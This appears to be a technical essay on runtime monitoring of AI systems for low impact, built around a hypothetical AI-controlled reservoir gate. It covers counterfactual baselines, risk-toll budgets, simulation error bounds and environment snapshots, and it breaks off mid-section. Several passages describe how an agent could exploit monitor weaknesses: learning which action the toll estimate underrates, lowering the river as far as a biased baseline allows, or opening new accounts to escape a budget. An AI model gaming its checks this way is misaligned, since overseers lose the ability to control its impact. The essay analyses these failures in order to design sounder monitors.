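A structural causal model treats chance as a hidden input. It consists of a function f and a probability distribution for a noise term U, and the next state is

s′ = f(s, a, U),

where s is the current state and a is the action. With U fixed, nothing in the model is random. To answer a counterfactual question, one takes three steps:

1. Infer which values of U could have produced the recorded outcome, and how likely each is.
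2. Replace the recorded action with the default.
3. Calculate the outcome again with the inferred values of U.

Feeding the recorded rain into the baseline simulation is a simple case of step 1, in which the gauges have measured the noise. For the cracks, the operator has to infer it. Suppose U is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and compare two models:

| Model | Collapse with the AI system | Collapse under the standard setting |
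|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | if U < 0.3 | if U < 0.3 |
| Opposite causes | if U < 0.3 | if U ≥ 0.7 |

In both models, the bank collapses with probability 0.3 under either setting, and today's collapse implies that U was below 0.3. With U below 0.3, the bank would have collapsed under the standard setting in the shared-cause model but not in the other.

More data can't settle which model is right, because each day shows the outcome under only one setting. Under either model, a thousand days at each setting would produce about 300 collapses per group. Oberst and Sontag likewise note that data alone cannot distinguish their own model from any other mechanism with the same probabilities. Anyone who uses a structural causal model therefore has to argue that it is plausible.

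Oberst and Sontag propose a condition for this purpose, called counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome i occurred. Its probability was pᵢ under the recorded action and would have been pᵢ′ under the alternative. The outcome can change to j only if pⱼ′/pⱼ is greater than pᵢ′/pᵢ, meaning the alternative increases j's probability relative to i's. For the bank, both ratios are 1, so the condition implies the bank would have collapsed anyway. This seems reasonable for a bank with a shared cause but is false for the bank with opposite causes.

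The Gumbel-max model is a structural causal model that meets this condition. Each possible outcome j gets the score log pⱼ + gⱼ, where gⱼ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and the outcome with the highest score occurs. To compute the counterfactual, we keep the inferred noise values and change only the probabilities. The method works for any finite list of outcomes, which has made it popular for Markov decision processes, models that give the probability of each next state for every state and action.

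Oberst and Sontag tested the method on simulated patients with sepsis. They learned a model from 1,000 patient histories, deliberately leaving out blood glucose and diabetes, and used it to derive a new treatment policy. The new policy was worse than the one that had produced the histories, but the counterfactual estimate and two standard methods all indicated that it was better. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. For one of them, all five sampled counterfactual runs ended in discharge from hospital, although the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The method is meant to select such cases for experts to review.

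Choosing the baseline run by similarity requires no probabilities, but it still requires choosing which features of the runs to compare. Finkbeiner and Siber count one run as further from the recorded run than another if, on these features, it changes everything the other changes and something more. If the features include the state of the bank, the closest run under the standard setting also has a collapse, so the AI system appears to have had no effect. If they include only the weather, runs with and without a collapse are equally close, so we can conclude that the bank might have stayed intact, but not that it would have.

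### Bounds that hold for every causal model

An analyst can calculate the lowest and highest answers that any compatible structural causal model gives, instead of picking one model. Searching for these bounds directly is hard because, in a Markov decision process, each value of the noise has to specify the next state for every combination of state and action. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 10⁴⁰ values to consider. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that short formulas give the exact bounds without this search. Calculating the bounds this way was 4 to 251 times faster than sampling from the Gumbel-max model.

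Lally and colleagues also show that using a single model can hide how uncertain a counterfactual is. In their three-state example, a system has moved from state 0 to state 1, and the question is where it would have gone from a different starting state. From that state, it normally reaches state 0 with probability 0.4 and state 2 with probability 0.6. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability of each could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The Gumbel-max model gives 0.35 and 0.65. Lally and colleagues object that state 2 was also possible in the recorded step but didn't occur, so the observation gives no reason to consider it more likely. They therefore add an assumption that rules out such increases. Combined with stability, this assumption gives exactly 0.4 and 0.6.

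In larger tests, they compared two kinds of policy for improving on recorded runs. One kind maximised the reward under the least favourable compatible causal model, and the other relied on the Gumbel-max model. The last two columns give the average reward that each policy would earn if the least favourable model were the true one:

| Environment | Average width of the bounds, both assumptions | Average width, no assumptions | Worst-case reward, robust policy | Worst-case reward, Gumbel-max policy |
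|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, more predictable | 0.08 | 0.10 | 346 | 304 |
| Grid, less predictable | 0.55 | 0.65 | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen lake | 0.31 | 0.36 | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft | 0.18 | 0.19 | −99 | −221 |

The robust policies should do best in this comparison, since the test measures what they optimise. For a monitor, the widths of the bounds are more informative. In the less predictable grid, the bounds for a single step cover more than half of the 0-to-1 scale on average, and this uncertainty can compound over a long run. Accepting the two assumptions narrows the bounds only slightly.

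These results assume that the transition probabilities are known. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) drops this assumption and estimates an interval for each probability from data. If the intervals contain the true probabilities with 90% confidence, the counterfactual bounds are also correct with 90% confidence. In the more predictable grid, the average lower and upper bounds on the reward that a better policy would have earned were 183 and 398 with 10,000 recorded paths, and 241 and 389 with a million. With the true probabilities, they were 249 and 387. More data cannot close the gap between 249 and 387, because it comes from not knowing the causal model.

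A monitor can use such bounds as it would an error bound. Suppose the requirement is that, for any collapse, the probability that the AI system made the difference is at most 0.5. The monitor reports a violation if the lower bound is above 0.5, satisfaction if the upper bound is at most 0.5, and no verdict otherwise. For today's collapse the bounds are 0 and 1, so the monitor reports no verdict.

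### Requirements on distributions

The designer can avoid this problem by comparing the two distributions instead of matched runs. For example, the designer could require that the probability of a collapse be at most 0.05 higher with the AI system than under the standard setting. When both probabilities are 0.3, the AI system meets this requirement.

A requirement on the distribution of outcomes lets harms and benefits to different people cancel out. Suppose 30% of patients die under the usual treatment. A new policy that saves all of them but causes the deaths of an equal number of others leaves the probability of death at 30%, so the requirement counts it as having no impact. But a system has to act before anyone knows how chance events will turn out, so its decision can only respond to probabilities. A requirement on distributions therefore suits the control of decisions, while deciding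 blame or compensation for a particular harm requires the counterfactual.

Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018), in *HyperPCTL*, introduce a logic for such requirements, which are called probabilistic hyperproperties. Its quantifiers range over starting states instead of runs, and its formulas can compare the probabilities of what follows from each. With F for "at some point", the requirement on the bank becomes:

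The requirement applies to every pair of states that are identical except that one has the AI label and the other has the standard label. The probability of eventually reaching collapse from the AI-labelled state may exceed the probability from the standard-labelled state by at most 0.05.

Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour use the logic for noninterference. In one of their programs, two threads race to set a public output to 1 or 2. The larger a secret number is, the longer one thread is delayed and the more likely the output is 2. Both outputs remain possible whatever the secret is, so the secret leaks only through their probabilities.

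HyperPCTL can also express the probability that by evening the bank has collapsed in the run from σ but not in the run from σ′, which looks like the counterfactual question. However, the logic evaluates such formulas on copies of the model that run side by side, and it multiplies their transition probabilities. The copies are therefore independent, and the result is always 0.21. This is correct for two separate days, but it doesn't measure how often the AI system makes the difference on one day.

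Checking a HyperPCTL formula on a Markov chain, where every choice of action is already fixed, takes time polynomial in the size of the chain. If the formula also has to cover different ways of choosing actions, no algorithm works in every case. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (2020) and *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (2020) each prove this for their own logic. The first also shows that the problem becomes solvable if each choice depends only on the current state and involves no randomness.

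All of these are methods for checking a model before deployment. A monitor that receives only action runs can test the AI system's own probability of a collapse, but the default probability must come from the model or from a randomised comparison group. If the default probability in the model is 0.3, the system's own probability must be at most 0.35, and 50 collapses in 100 comparable days would be strong evidence that it is higher. The monitor still could not give a permanent verdict, because a system that meets the limit could produce 50 collapses by chance.

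### Charging each action for the risk it adds

A requirement on distributions can also apply to each action just before it happens. In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, published in May 2026, Hao-Hsuan Chen proposes to charge an AI agent for each action with outside effects. The charge, or toll, is the difference in risk between the action and a fixed safe default:

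toll(a) = ρₜ(L if a, then π⁺) − ρₜ(L if a⁰, then π⁺).

Here a is the intended action, a⁰ is the safe default, and L is the total loss at the end. After either action, the policy π⁺ chooses all later actions. The risk measure ρₜ turns each distribution of losses into one number, using what is known at time t. If the intended action is to send an email, the safe default might be to save a draft.

Suppose a collapse costs €1 million, and a gate movement raises its probability from 0.30 to 0.35. If ρₜ is the expected loss, the toll is €50,000. Chen's standard choice is the entropic risk measure, (1/γ) · log E[exp(γL)], which gives more weight to large losses as γ increases. With L in millions of euros and γ = 1, the toll is about €55,000. If the movement leaves the probability at 0.30, the toll is zero under either measure. The toll compares two forecasts, so it answers the interventional question,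 although Chen calls it counterfactual.

The agent starts with a budget B₀. Calculating every toll exactly would take too long, so a software check uses a cautious upper estimate. If the estimate fits within the remaining budget, the check allows the action and deducts the estimate. Otherwise it blocks the action, substitutes the safe default or refers the decision to a human. With a budget of €100,000 and successive estimates of €55,000, €30,000 and €25,000, the first two actions go ahead and the third doesn't, because only €15,000 remains.

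Chen's budget theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true tolls of all executed actions add up to at most B₀, counting negative tolls as zero. This follows because the deductions can't exceed the budget, and each true toll is at most its deduction as long as the upper estimates are correct. The theorem limits only the risk that the actions add, so a run can stay within a budget of €100,000 and still end in a collapse that costs €1 million.

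A budget also addresses a weakness of the last-step baseline, under which twelve gate movements of 4 cm each all stay within a limit of 10 cm per step. In one variant of the toll, the charge depends on the accumulated effect. At €1,000 per centimetre, the twelve movements cost €48,000, the same as a single movement of 48 cm. Chen's proof covers only actions on the same account, so it would not cover an agent that could open a new account for each movement.

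The budget theorem assumes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the upper estimates are correct at once. Conformal prediction can produce such estimates from past errors. Suppose the operator has calculated the exact tolls of 99 past actions and compared them with quick estimates. Adding the fifth-largest shortfall to each new quick estimate makes it high enough with probability at least 95%. This guarantee requires the new action to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 100 actions is equally likely. Protecting a whole sequence requires a larger margin, because if errors are independent and each estimate is correct with probability 95%, the chance that 20 estimates are all correct is only about 36%.

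An agent that adapts to the gate breaks exchangeability. Suppose it can lower the river in ten ways, and the quick estimate is far too low for one of them. The gate blocks the other nine, so the agent learns to use the one that passes. An error that was rare among the 99 past actions then affects almost every action the agent executes, and the old margin is no longer enough to keep the agent within budget. Chen refers to conformal methods that adjust while the agent acts, but doesn't prove that they work against every adaptive agent.

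## How model error limits what a baseline simulation can certify

The interval monitor is only as reliable as its error bound δ. To simulate a day, a river model makes 24 hourly predictions, each starting from the result of the one before. A model that is accurate over one hour can therefore be far off by the evening. The calculation below assumes that the starting state, the weather and the gate setting fully determine the level.

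### How a small hourly error grows

For simplicity, we treat the downstream level as the river's whole state. The calculation needs two numbers. The first, η, is the largest error the model can make in one hour if it starts from the correct level. The second, L, measures how sensitive the river is to its starting level. Two levels that are x cm apart at the start of an hour, with the same weather and gate setting, are at most L · x cm apart at the end.

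Let bₜ be the true baseline level after t hours, mₜ the simulated one, and eₜ the distance between them. The function f gives the river's true response to one hour at the standard setting, and g gives the model's response. Then

eₜ₊₁ = |g(mₜ) − f(bₜ)| ≤ |g(mₜ) − f(mₜ)| + |f(mₜ) − f(bₜ)| ≤ η + L · eₜ.

The first term is the new error from this hour, and the second is the old error after the river has enlarged or reduced it. If the simulation starts from the correct level, the error is at most η after one hour, η + Lη after two, and so on. After t hours the bound is

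δ = η(1 + L + … + Lᵗ⁻¹) = η(Lᵗ − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply ηt if L = 1. This is a standard result in reinforcement learning, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits a version of it to Asadi and colleagues (2018).

Suppose η is 0.5 cm and L is 1.05. With a tolerance of 10 cm, the interval monitor can then give these verdicts:

| Hour | δ | Satisfied if the estimated impact is | Violated if the estimated impact is |
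|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.4 cm | at most 6.6 cm | above 13.4 cm |
| 14 | 9.8 cm | at most 0.2 cm | above 19.8 cm |
| 15 | 10.8 cm | never | above 20.8 cm |
| 24 | 22.3 cm | never | above 32.3 cm |

From hour 15, the monitor can never report "satisfied", even if the recorded and simulated levels are identical, because the true impact could still be 10.8 cm. It therefore can never report "satisfied" for a whole day. It can still report a large violation. If the AI system drains the river to 120 cm and the simulation gives 200 cm, the 80 cm difference is far above the threshold. But an impact of up to 54.5 cm can go undetected at hour 24, because the model's error may make it look 22.3 cm smaller.

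A better model, with η halved to 0.25 cm, extends the period in which "satisfied" is possible from 14 hours to only 22. The value of L matters more. With η at 0.5 cm and L = 1, δ grows by the same amount every hour and reaches 12 cm at hour 24. With L = 0.9, old errors shrink and δ never exceeds 5 cm, however long the simulation runs. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) distinguishes the same three cases for learned models. A river may well have L below 1, because water usually runs off faster when the level is higher, which reduces the difference between two levels. An error in the amount of stored water lasts longer, because the extra water stays in the reservoir until the gate lets it out.

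An error in the starting level also grows. The formula in *SJEPA* (2026) includes it as an extra term, Lᵗ · e₀. If the gauge is off by 1 cm in the morning, the term adds 3.2 cm to δ at hour 24.

Both numbers must be guaranteed for the right levels, which is harder than measuring them on a few test days. In the derivation above, as in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026), L describes the real river. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) splits the error differently, using the model's own sensitivity, which an engineer can calculate from the model's equations. But then η must hold at the true baseline levels, which nobody observes. Both versions of the bound require knowing how the real river behaves at the standard setting.

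The bound is also pessimistic because it doesn't allow for errors that cancel out, as *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) points out. Measured errors can grow slowly, as *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) found for a learned model that predicts compressed descriptions of video frames. After one planning step, the model's error was 6.6% of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and after fifteen steps it was 18.9%. This is good evidence against the idea that long simulations always collapse. However, the measurement relied on recordings of what happened after the same actions, and no such recording exists for today's baseline run. A small average error on past recordings also doesn't guarantee a small error today.

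One could also train a model to predict the evening level directly from the morning state and the day's weather. This avoids the hourly recursion, but *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) notes that a direct prediction over a longer period can be harder to learn. For the reservoir, training would also require records of many whole days at the standard setting.

### Restarting the baseline every hour

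The last-step baseline starts each simulated hour from the recorded level, so δ stays at 0.5 cm all day. The monitor can report "satisfied" for any hour with an estimated impact of at most 9.5 cm, but this verdict covers only the last hour's action.

It is tempting to work out the total from the hourly results. Let dₜ be the total impact after t hours, and let iₜ₊₁ be the impact of the next hour's action, which is the distance between the recorded level and the level after an hour at the standard setting from the same start. Then

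dₜ₊₁ ≤ iₜ₊₁ + L · dₜ.

This is the earlier recursion with the hourly impact in place of the model error. If every estimated hourly impact is zero, each true impact could still be 0.5 cm, so the total after 24 hours could again be 22.3 cm. Restarting makes the hourly comparisons precise, but the total is no more certain. Its one advantage is that η only has to hold for an hour at the standard setting starting from each recorded level, rather than from levels that only the baseline run reaches.

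Fresh observations help when they are available. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested a planner that saw only the first observation of each episode and then relied on its own predicted states. It succeeded in 23% of episodes when planning five steps ahead and 36% when planning thirty. With a new observation after every step, the success rates rose to 30% and 52%. A simulation of the whole baseline run also has to rely on its own predictions, because nobody can observe the baseline partway through and correct the model. The comparison is indirect, since success also depends on how well the planner uses its predictions.

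### Checking the model against the log

Conformance monitoring can still detect a wrong model from the log by comparing each recorded transition with those the model allows. The best-known method is ModelPlex, which Mitsch and Platzer (2016) developed for systems that combine software with physical processes, such as cars and aircraft. Engineers first prove that a model of the system is safe. While the real system operates, the monitor checks whether it still behaves like the model, because the proof applies only if it does.

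Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. In the model, a controller chooses a flow that can't fill the tank before the next check, and the level then changes by the flow multiplied by the elapsed time. The monitor checks whether any run of the model leads from one reading to the next. If the level is 50 cm and the chosen flow adds 1 cm per second for 4 seconds, the second reading should be 54 cm. If it is 51 cm, the tank may have a leak or the valve may have stuck, and a fallback controller takes over. In practice, the monitor allows some slack for physical effects that the model leaves out.

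A simpler monitor that checked only whether the tank had overflowed would detect the overflow too late to prevent it, so ModelPlex has two further checks. One rejects control commands that the proven model doesn't allow, and the other tests whether a command could become unsafe before the next reading if the real system deviates from the model by a limited amount. Mitsch and Platzer stress that this limit is an assumption. No guarantee would be possible if the real system could deviate arbitrarily far from the model.

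The reservoir operator can apply the same idea every hour by running the model from the last recorded level, with the gate where the AI system actually put it. If the prediction is more than 0.5 cm from the next reading, η was too small for that hour, and the operator should withdraw every verdict that relied on it. This test is stricter than simulating the whole day with the recorded gate movements, where the bound would allow an error of up to 22.3 cm by the evening.

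Inaccurate gauges weaken the check. If each reading may be off by 0.3 cm, only a discrepancy above about 1.1 cm refutes the assumed η, because both readings add uncertainty. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, extend their method to uncertain sensors and actuators. They note that the variables responsible for a model's accuracy may be impossible to measure, so the monitor has to use changes in other variables as indirect evidence.

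The operator might also use the discrepancies to correct the baseline simulation. If the log is 0.4 cm below the prediction every hour, the river may be losing water through a leak that would also exist under the standard setting, and subtracting 0.4 cm from each simulated hourly value would improve the baseline. But if the discrepancy came from a passing disturbance, the correction adds an error. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) found this pattern in planning experiments that carried the last observed error over to the next attempt. The correction raised success rates when a fault persisted, but lowered them when the disturbances were fresh and the target was easy to meet.

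### Why a passed check doesn't confirm the baseline

A conformance check can refute the model, but it can't confirm the model for states that only the baseline run visits. Suppose that on a wet day the AI system keeps the river between 195 and 200 cm, and the model's hourly predictions for this recorded run are all correct. The recorded run ends at 198 cm, while the simulation shows the river rising to 215 cm under the standard setting. With δ assumed to be 5 cm, the monitor calculates an impact of at least 12 cm and reports a violation. But the model omits a meadow that the river spills into above 205 cm, and under the standard setting the river would actually have stopped at 206 cm. The true impact was 8 cm, so the AI system stayed within the limit.

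The readings from that day could not have exposed the mistake, because the AI system kept the river below the meadow. The better a system is at avoiding unusual states, the less data its log contains about them. ModelPlex doesn't have this problem because it only has to show that the proof applies to the run it observes, while a low-impact monitor needs information about the baseline run, which it never observes.

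The gate setting causes a similar difficulty even when the levels are the same. The log records what happens at 198 cm with the gate where the AI system put it, but the baseline depends on what would happen at that level with the gate at the standard setting. The log provides direct evidence of this only for hours when the AI system happens to choose the standard setting.

In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) study how to assess a digital twin, a simulation meant to predict how a real process responds to different actions. They call a twin interventionally correct if, for every starting state and every sequence of actions, its outputs have the same distribution as the real outcomes would have. Records of what people or systems chose to do, however many are collected, can't certify this without strong assumptions, such as that nothing unrecorded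 influenced both the choices and the outcomes. The records can still show that a twin is wrong, and Cornish and colleagues developed a statistical test for this that doesn't need those assumptions. They applied it to the Pulse Physiology Engine, a simulator of the human body, using records of intensive-care patients.

Their test builds on a bound by the economist Charles Manski, which is easy to apply to the reservoir. Suppose human operators left the gate at the standard setting on 80 of 100 days, and the evening level on those days averaged 195 cm. On the other 20 days they moved the gate, perhaps because they saw a flood coming. Physical limits put the level under the standard setting between 150 and 250 cm on any day. The average for all 100 days under the standard setting must then lie between

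0.8 · 195 + 0.2 · 150 = 186 cm and 0.8 · 195 + 0.2 · 250 = 206 cm.

A model that gives an average of 210 cm for these days is wrong, whatever reasons the operators had, but one that gives 200 cm passes even though the true average may be 188 cm. If the AI system controlled the gate on all 100 days, the range would be 150 to 250 cm, and the records could rule out almost no model.

If chance affects the river, even an interventionally correct twin need not predict any particular run accurately, as Cornish and colleagues point out, so it doesn't supply δ.

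### An experiment with simulated software

*CTE-Bench* (Zhang, September 2026) measures how well language models predict the behaviour of software after a change, with and without feedback. It has 255 scenarios based on six small Python services, including a bank ledger, a shopping cart and a rate limiter, which restricts how often a user can make a request. The model receives the service's code, a record of earlier calls and responses, and a description of one change to the code or the stored data. It then predicts the responses to 40 further calls, one at a time. Running the changed service gives the correct answers.

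In one scenario, a change to the rate limiter makes it reject requests of size 1, which causes three of the later calls to fail. Three others succeed or fail as before but return different counts or fields, because the rejections altered what data was stored. To predict these results, a model must track the consequences of the change.

Zhang scores mainly the 2,476 responses that differ from what the unchanged service would have given. Scoring all responses would be misleading, because a program that ignores the change gets 75.7% of them right but none of the changed ones. A baseline simulator could have the same weakness. One that copied the log would be accurate in every hour without an impact but would never report a violation.

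The four models received the earlier responses in three different ways. In the first, the prompt contained the correct responses to recent calls. In the second, it left out all earlier calls made after the change. In the third, called free rollout, it contained the model's own earlier predictions. The table gives the percentage of changed responses that each model predicted exactly:

| Model | Correct answers shown | No feedback | Free rollout |
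|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 61.2 | 24.6 | 27.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61.7 | 29.0 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 54.3 | 23.2 | 24.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.4 | 25.1 | 27.3 |

Every model lost about half its score or more when it wasn't given correct answers. In free rollout, the first mistake typically came at the second or third call. DeepSeek V4-Flash predicted all 40 responses correctly in 1.2% of scenarios, and the other models never did.

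Zhang concludes that errors compound, and accuracy in free rollout did fall between the first ten calls and the last twenty. But the models scored slightly lower with no feedback than with their own predictions as feedback, so feeding mistakes back can't be the only reason for the low scores. The correct answers also gave the models information about the service's state, and without those answers the models often failed to track it.

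A baseline simulation resembles free rollout because it never receives a true baseline level after the branching point. It computes the noon level from its own result for eleven o'clock. Good one-hour predictions from recorded levels are comparable to the first column of the table, so they can make a simulation that has to run all day seem much more accurate than it is.

The percentages don't carry over to a river model. Zhang's simulators are language models that predict text without running any code. The tested changes are also artificial, and each answer has to match exactly, whereas a monitor can accept an error of a few centimetres. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost points because about 15% of its answers were in an unreadable format. Extended reasoning raised DeepSeek V4-Flash's score from 24.6% to 34.5% without feedback, and from 62.3% to 81.1% with correct answers on a slightly smaller set of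 scenarios.

The benchmark also indicates how often a simulator predicts effects that did not occur. In 106 scenarios where the change affected none of the later responses, the models predicted only 82.3% to 84.5% of responses correctly, even when given the correct earlier answers. A monitor that relied on such a simulator would raise false alarms.

### Variables the model omits

An accurate error bound covers only the variables the monitor compares. If the AI system often releases cold water from the bottom of the reservoir, it may kill trout eggs downstream while the monitor correctly reports that the level stayed within 10 cm of the baseline. To monitor temperature too, the operator would need both a thermometer and a model of the water temperature under the standard setting.

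Omitting a variable is harmless if that variable affects nothing in the comparison. In the simulations in *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), predicted positions stayed on the true path when noise was added to variables irrelevant to the task, but diverged more at each step when it was added to relevant ones.

An omitted influence can also make the monitor wrong about the level itself. Suppose the AI system publishes its planned releases, and farmers who read them pump more water from the river. The model omits this influence and treats pumping as an outside input, so the baseline simulation copies the amounts from the log. If the additional pumping lowers the river by 7 cm, it also lowers the simulated baseline by about 7 cm, and the effect disappears from the difference between the two levels. If the monitor then estimates an impact of 6 cm, the true impact is about 13 cm. The conformance check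 doesn't reveal that pumping was wrongly treated as an outside input, because the model predicts the recorded level correctly when it receives the recorded pumping.

The closest measured case is a driving agent with a learned world model. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) tested whether the model's internal state still contained information about obstacles after it had predicted several steps ahead without new camera images. The ability to detect an obstacle from this state fell from 0.85 to 0.71 over 15 steps, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The planner's uncertainty measure scored 0.52 as a signal for obstacles, so it gave practically no warning of the loss. The agent avoided none of the obstacles unless it received their coordinates separately. This was a single training run, and the information faded during the simulation instead of being absent from the start, but it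 shows that a model can lose important information without its uncertainty estimate rising.

### Actions chosen where the model is wrong

A model's errors matter more when a planner uses the model to choose actions, because the planner searches for the actions with the best predicted result. *Second Thoughts* (2026) explains that the winning plan may score highly because of a prediction error, and that a wider search can make this more likely. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes the same problem in a survey of the field and finds that no known remedy eliminates accumulating errors.

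If 100 gate plans for the reservoir would each change the evening level by 12 cm, and the model's errors are spread evenly from −5 to +5 cm, its estimates range from 7 to 17 cm. About 30 of the plans then appear to stay within the 10 cm limit. The errors average zero over all the plans, but a planner that picks from those 30 always violates the limit. A guaranteed error bound of δ = 5 cm prevents this, because a plan then passes only if its estimated impact is at most 5 cm, and none of these plans does. A bound that holds for only 95% of plans offers no such protection, because the search may find the other 5%.

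In *When More Planning Hurts*, Josef Chen (2026) tested how additional search affected a simulated task in which a robot pushes a block into position. He varied the number of improvement steps at one planning decision and kept the later procedure the same. With 4, 8 and 12 steps, the planner completed 9, 8 and 7 of 16 trials. In the trials that changed from success to failure, the new plans had lower predicted costs, with one falling from 19.7 to 10.3. This is weak evidence, since all the changes occurred in a single scene, and Chen mentions other possible causes, such as a poor measure of distance to the goal.

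A baseline simulation is less exposed to this problem than a planner's model. The AI system chooses its own gate movements, but the simulated baseline always has the gate at the standard setting. If the baseline starts from the morning's state and copies only inputs that the AI system can't influence, the system's actions during the day can't change the baseline error, though the system can still exploit it. Suppose the model gives a baseline level of 188 cm on dry days, and the true level is 194 cm. A system that has learned how far the monitor lets it lower the river might lower it to 179 cm on those days. The estimated impact is then 9 cm and the true impact is 15 cm. With a correct δ of 6 cm, the monitor would give no verdict, but a monitor that relies on the best guess alone would approve.

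Restarted baselines give the system more influence because each simulated hour begins from a river level it has helped to set, so it could steer the river towards levels where the model is least accurate. An η that holds at every reachable level would still be enough, but an average measured on ordinary days would not.

### Asking what happens if the AI has no influence

An operator could ask a general predictive model what would happen if the AI system had no effect, instead of simulating the river at the standard setting. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a similar question for a different purpose. They describe a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events without pursuing goals of its own. Its predictions could still influence the world, as an election forecast can change how people vote. They therefore suggest asking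 for the probability of an event assuming that the prediction has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it immediately. For the reservoir, the operator would ask the model to assume that the gate controller, rather than the prediction, has no influence.

Such a question has a definite answer only if the assumption is possible according to the model. The probability of an event A given an assumption B is

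P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

If P(B) is zero, the numerator is also zero and the fraction is undefined. Bengio and colleagues warn that any answer would then be compatible with the system's training. An AI system that has controlled the gate every day for years could create this problem if the predictor has learned that the standard setting never occurs.

Small model errors can also change the answer a lot when the assumed setting is very improbable. Suppose the standard setting has a probability of 0.001 on a day like today, and the model puts the probability of the standard setting together with a level below 185 cm at 0.0004. The probability of a level below 185 cm given the standard setting is then 0.4. If the 0.0004 is off by 0.0002 in either direction, the correct answer is 0.2 or 0.6. Bengio and colleagues suggest rejecting questions whose assumption is impossible or too improbable,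 especially if a wrong answer could cause harm. A monitor can do this by giving no verdict.

The wording of the assumption also matters. If the records contain the standard setting only on days when operators took over during a flood, a probability conditioned on the standard setting describes flood days. The operator needs to know what would happen if someone set the gate to the standard position today, which requires a causal model. The Scientist AI is meant to learn such models and to keep several theories that explain the data rather than one, which could make its uncertainty more realistic. For example, one theory might have the river spilling into the meadow above 205 cm and another might not. Both would fit the log equally well, so the system could report both 206 cm and 215 cm as possible baseline levels.

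These levels form an over-approximation only if one of the theories is right about the baseline. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that no feasible amount of computation guarantees that a search will find all the good theories. If the true baseline level was 202 cm because of a second meadow that appears in none of the theories, a recorded level of 194 cm is within the 10 cm limit. The monitor still reports a violation, because 194 cm is more than 10 cm from both predicted levels.

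## Obtaining a real baseline run, or checking something that needs none

Software engineers can often rerun a program because they can copy it along with everything it works on. If an AI system affects only things stored on computers, the operator can let it work on one copy of them, apply the default to another, and compare the two actual runs. If the system affects anything that can't be copied, such as a river, the operator can replace the low-impact requirement with a stricter rule that refers only to the recorded run.

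### Running one program on two sets of inputs

Secure multi-execution runs several copies of a program on different inputs. Devriese and Piessens (2010) developed it in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* to stop programs from leaking secrets. In their example, a malicious script on a webmail page reads the user's e-mail and leaks it by adding the text to the address of an image it requests from an outside server. Under secure multi-execution, the browser runs the script twice. The public copy gets an undefined value in place of the e-mail, and only this copy may request the image. The private copy gets the real text, but the browser blocks its request. The outside server therefore receives only what the script can send without access to the e-mail.

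Reading some inputs has side effects. If the script prompts the user with "Are you sure?", running it twice would show the question twice. So only the public copy shows the question, and the private copy waits and reuses the answer.

Devriese and Piessens prove for a simple deterministic language that every program satisfies noninterference when run this way. If a program already satisfied noninterference in a strict sense that also covers whether it halts, its terminating runs keep the same inputs and outputs. A monitor that only watches the program can't provide both guarantees. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) explains that violations of noninterference can't be detected precisely, so methods that avoid false alarms silently change what the program does instead.

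Secure multi-execution therefore enforces a tolerance of zero. To stop the AI system's published plans from affecting how much water farmers pump, the operator could run the publishing program twice, once with the AI system's plan and once with the standard setting, and publish only the second result. But the published schedule would then be useless, because the gate wouldn't follow it.

The method also requires that secret inputs and private outputs never affect later public inputs. A river breaks this condition because the AI system changes the next gauge reading when it moves the gate, and both copies of the program receive that reading. To get a true baseline run, the operator has to copy the environment as well as the program.

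### Copying the environment

Consider an AI agent that tidies a company's file server overnight. Outside the agent's own folder, at most 10 files may differ in the morning from what they would have been without it. The operator can check this by saving a snapshot and branching from it:

1. Save the complete state of the server at midnight.
2. Start two copies from it, with the agent working in one and idle in the other.
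3. Deliver the same outside inputs, such as incoming files, to both copies at the same moments.
4. Count the files that differ, and report a violation as soon as there are more than 10.

If the server is deterministic, the error bound δ is zero, so the range in which the interval monitor has no verdict disappears. The operator can also run both copies as a trial and transfer the agent's changes to the real server only if the trial passes.

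The snapshot has to include running processes as well as files. *DeltaBox* (2026) divides the state of a software environment into the file system and the memory of running processes, which includes their open files. The agent frameworks SWE-agent and OpenHands use the version-control program Git to reset a code repository, which restores the files but not the running processes. A snapshot of a whole virtual machine includes the processes and takes 0.2 to 2 seconds to save and 0.12 to 0.7 seconds to restore, so an operator could create a new branch for many individual actions.

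Branching is becoming standard in software for AI agents. *Planarian* (2026) provides "snapshot", "rollback" and "fork" commands for local and remote environments. *RippleCP* (2026) uses two matched branches to measure whether saving a checkpoint helps a coding agent recover from a later failure. But its checkpoints leave out process state and use a transcript to reconstruct what the agent could see, so a branch may not be an exact copy.

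### Testing whether the copies are faithful

An operator can test a restored copy by running it unchanged and checking whether it repeats what originally happened. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues did this in *RESCUE* (2026), which studies whether alarms about robot failures are worth acting on. Their robots are simulated arms controlled by AI models, with 220 steps to complete each task.

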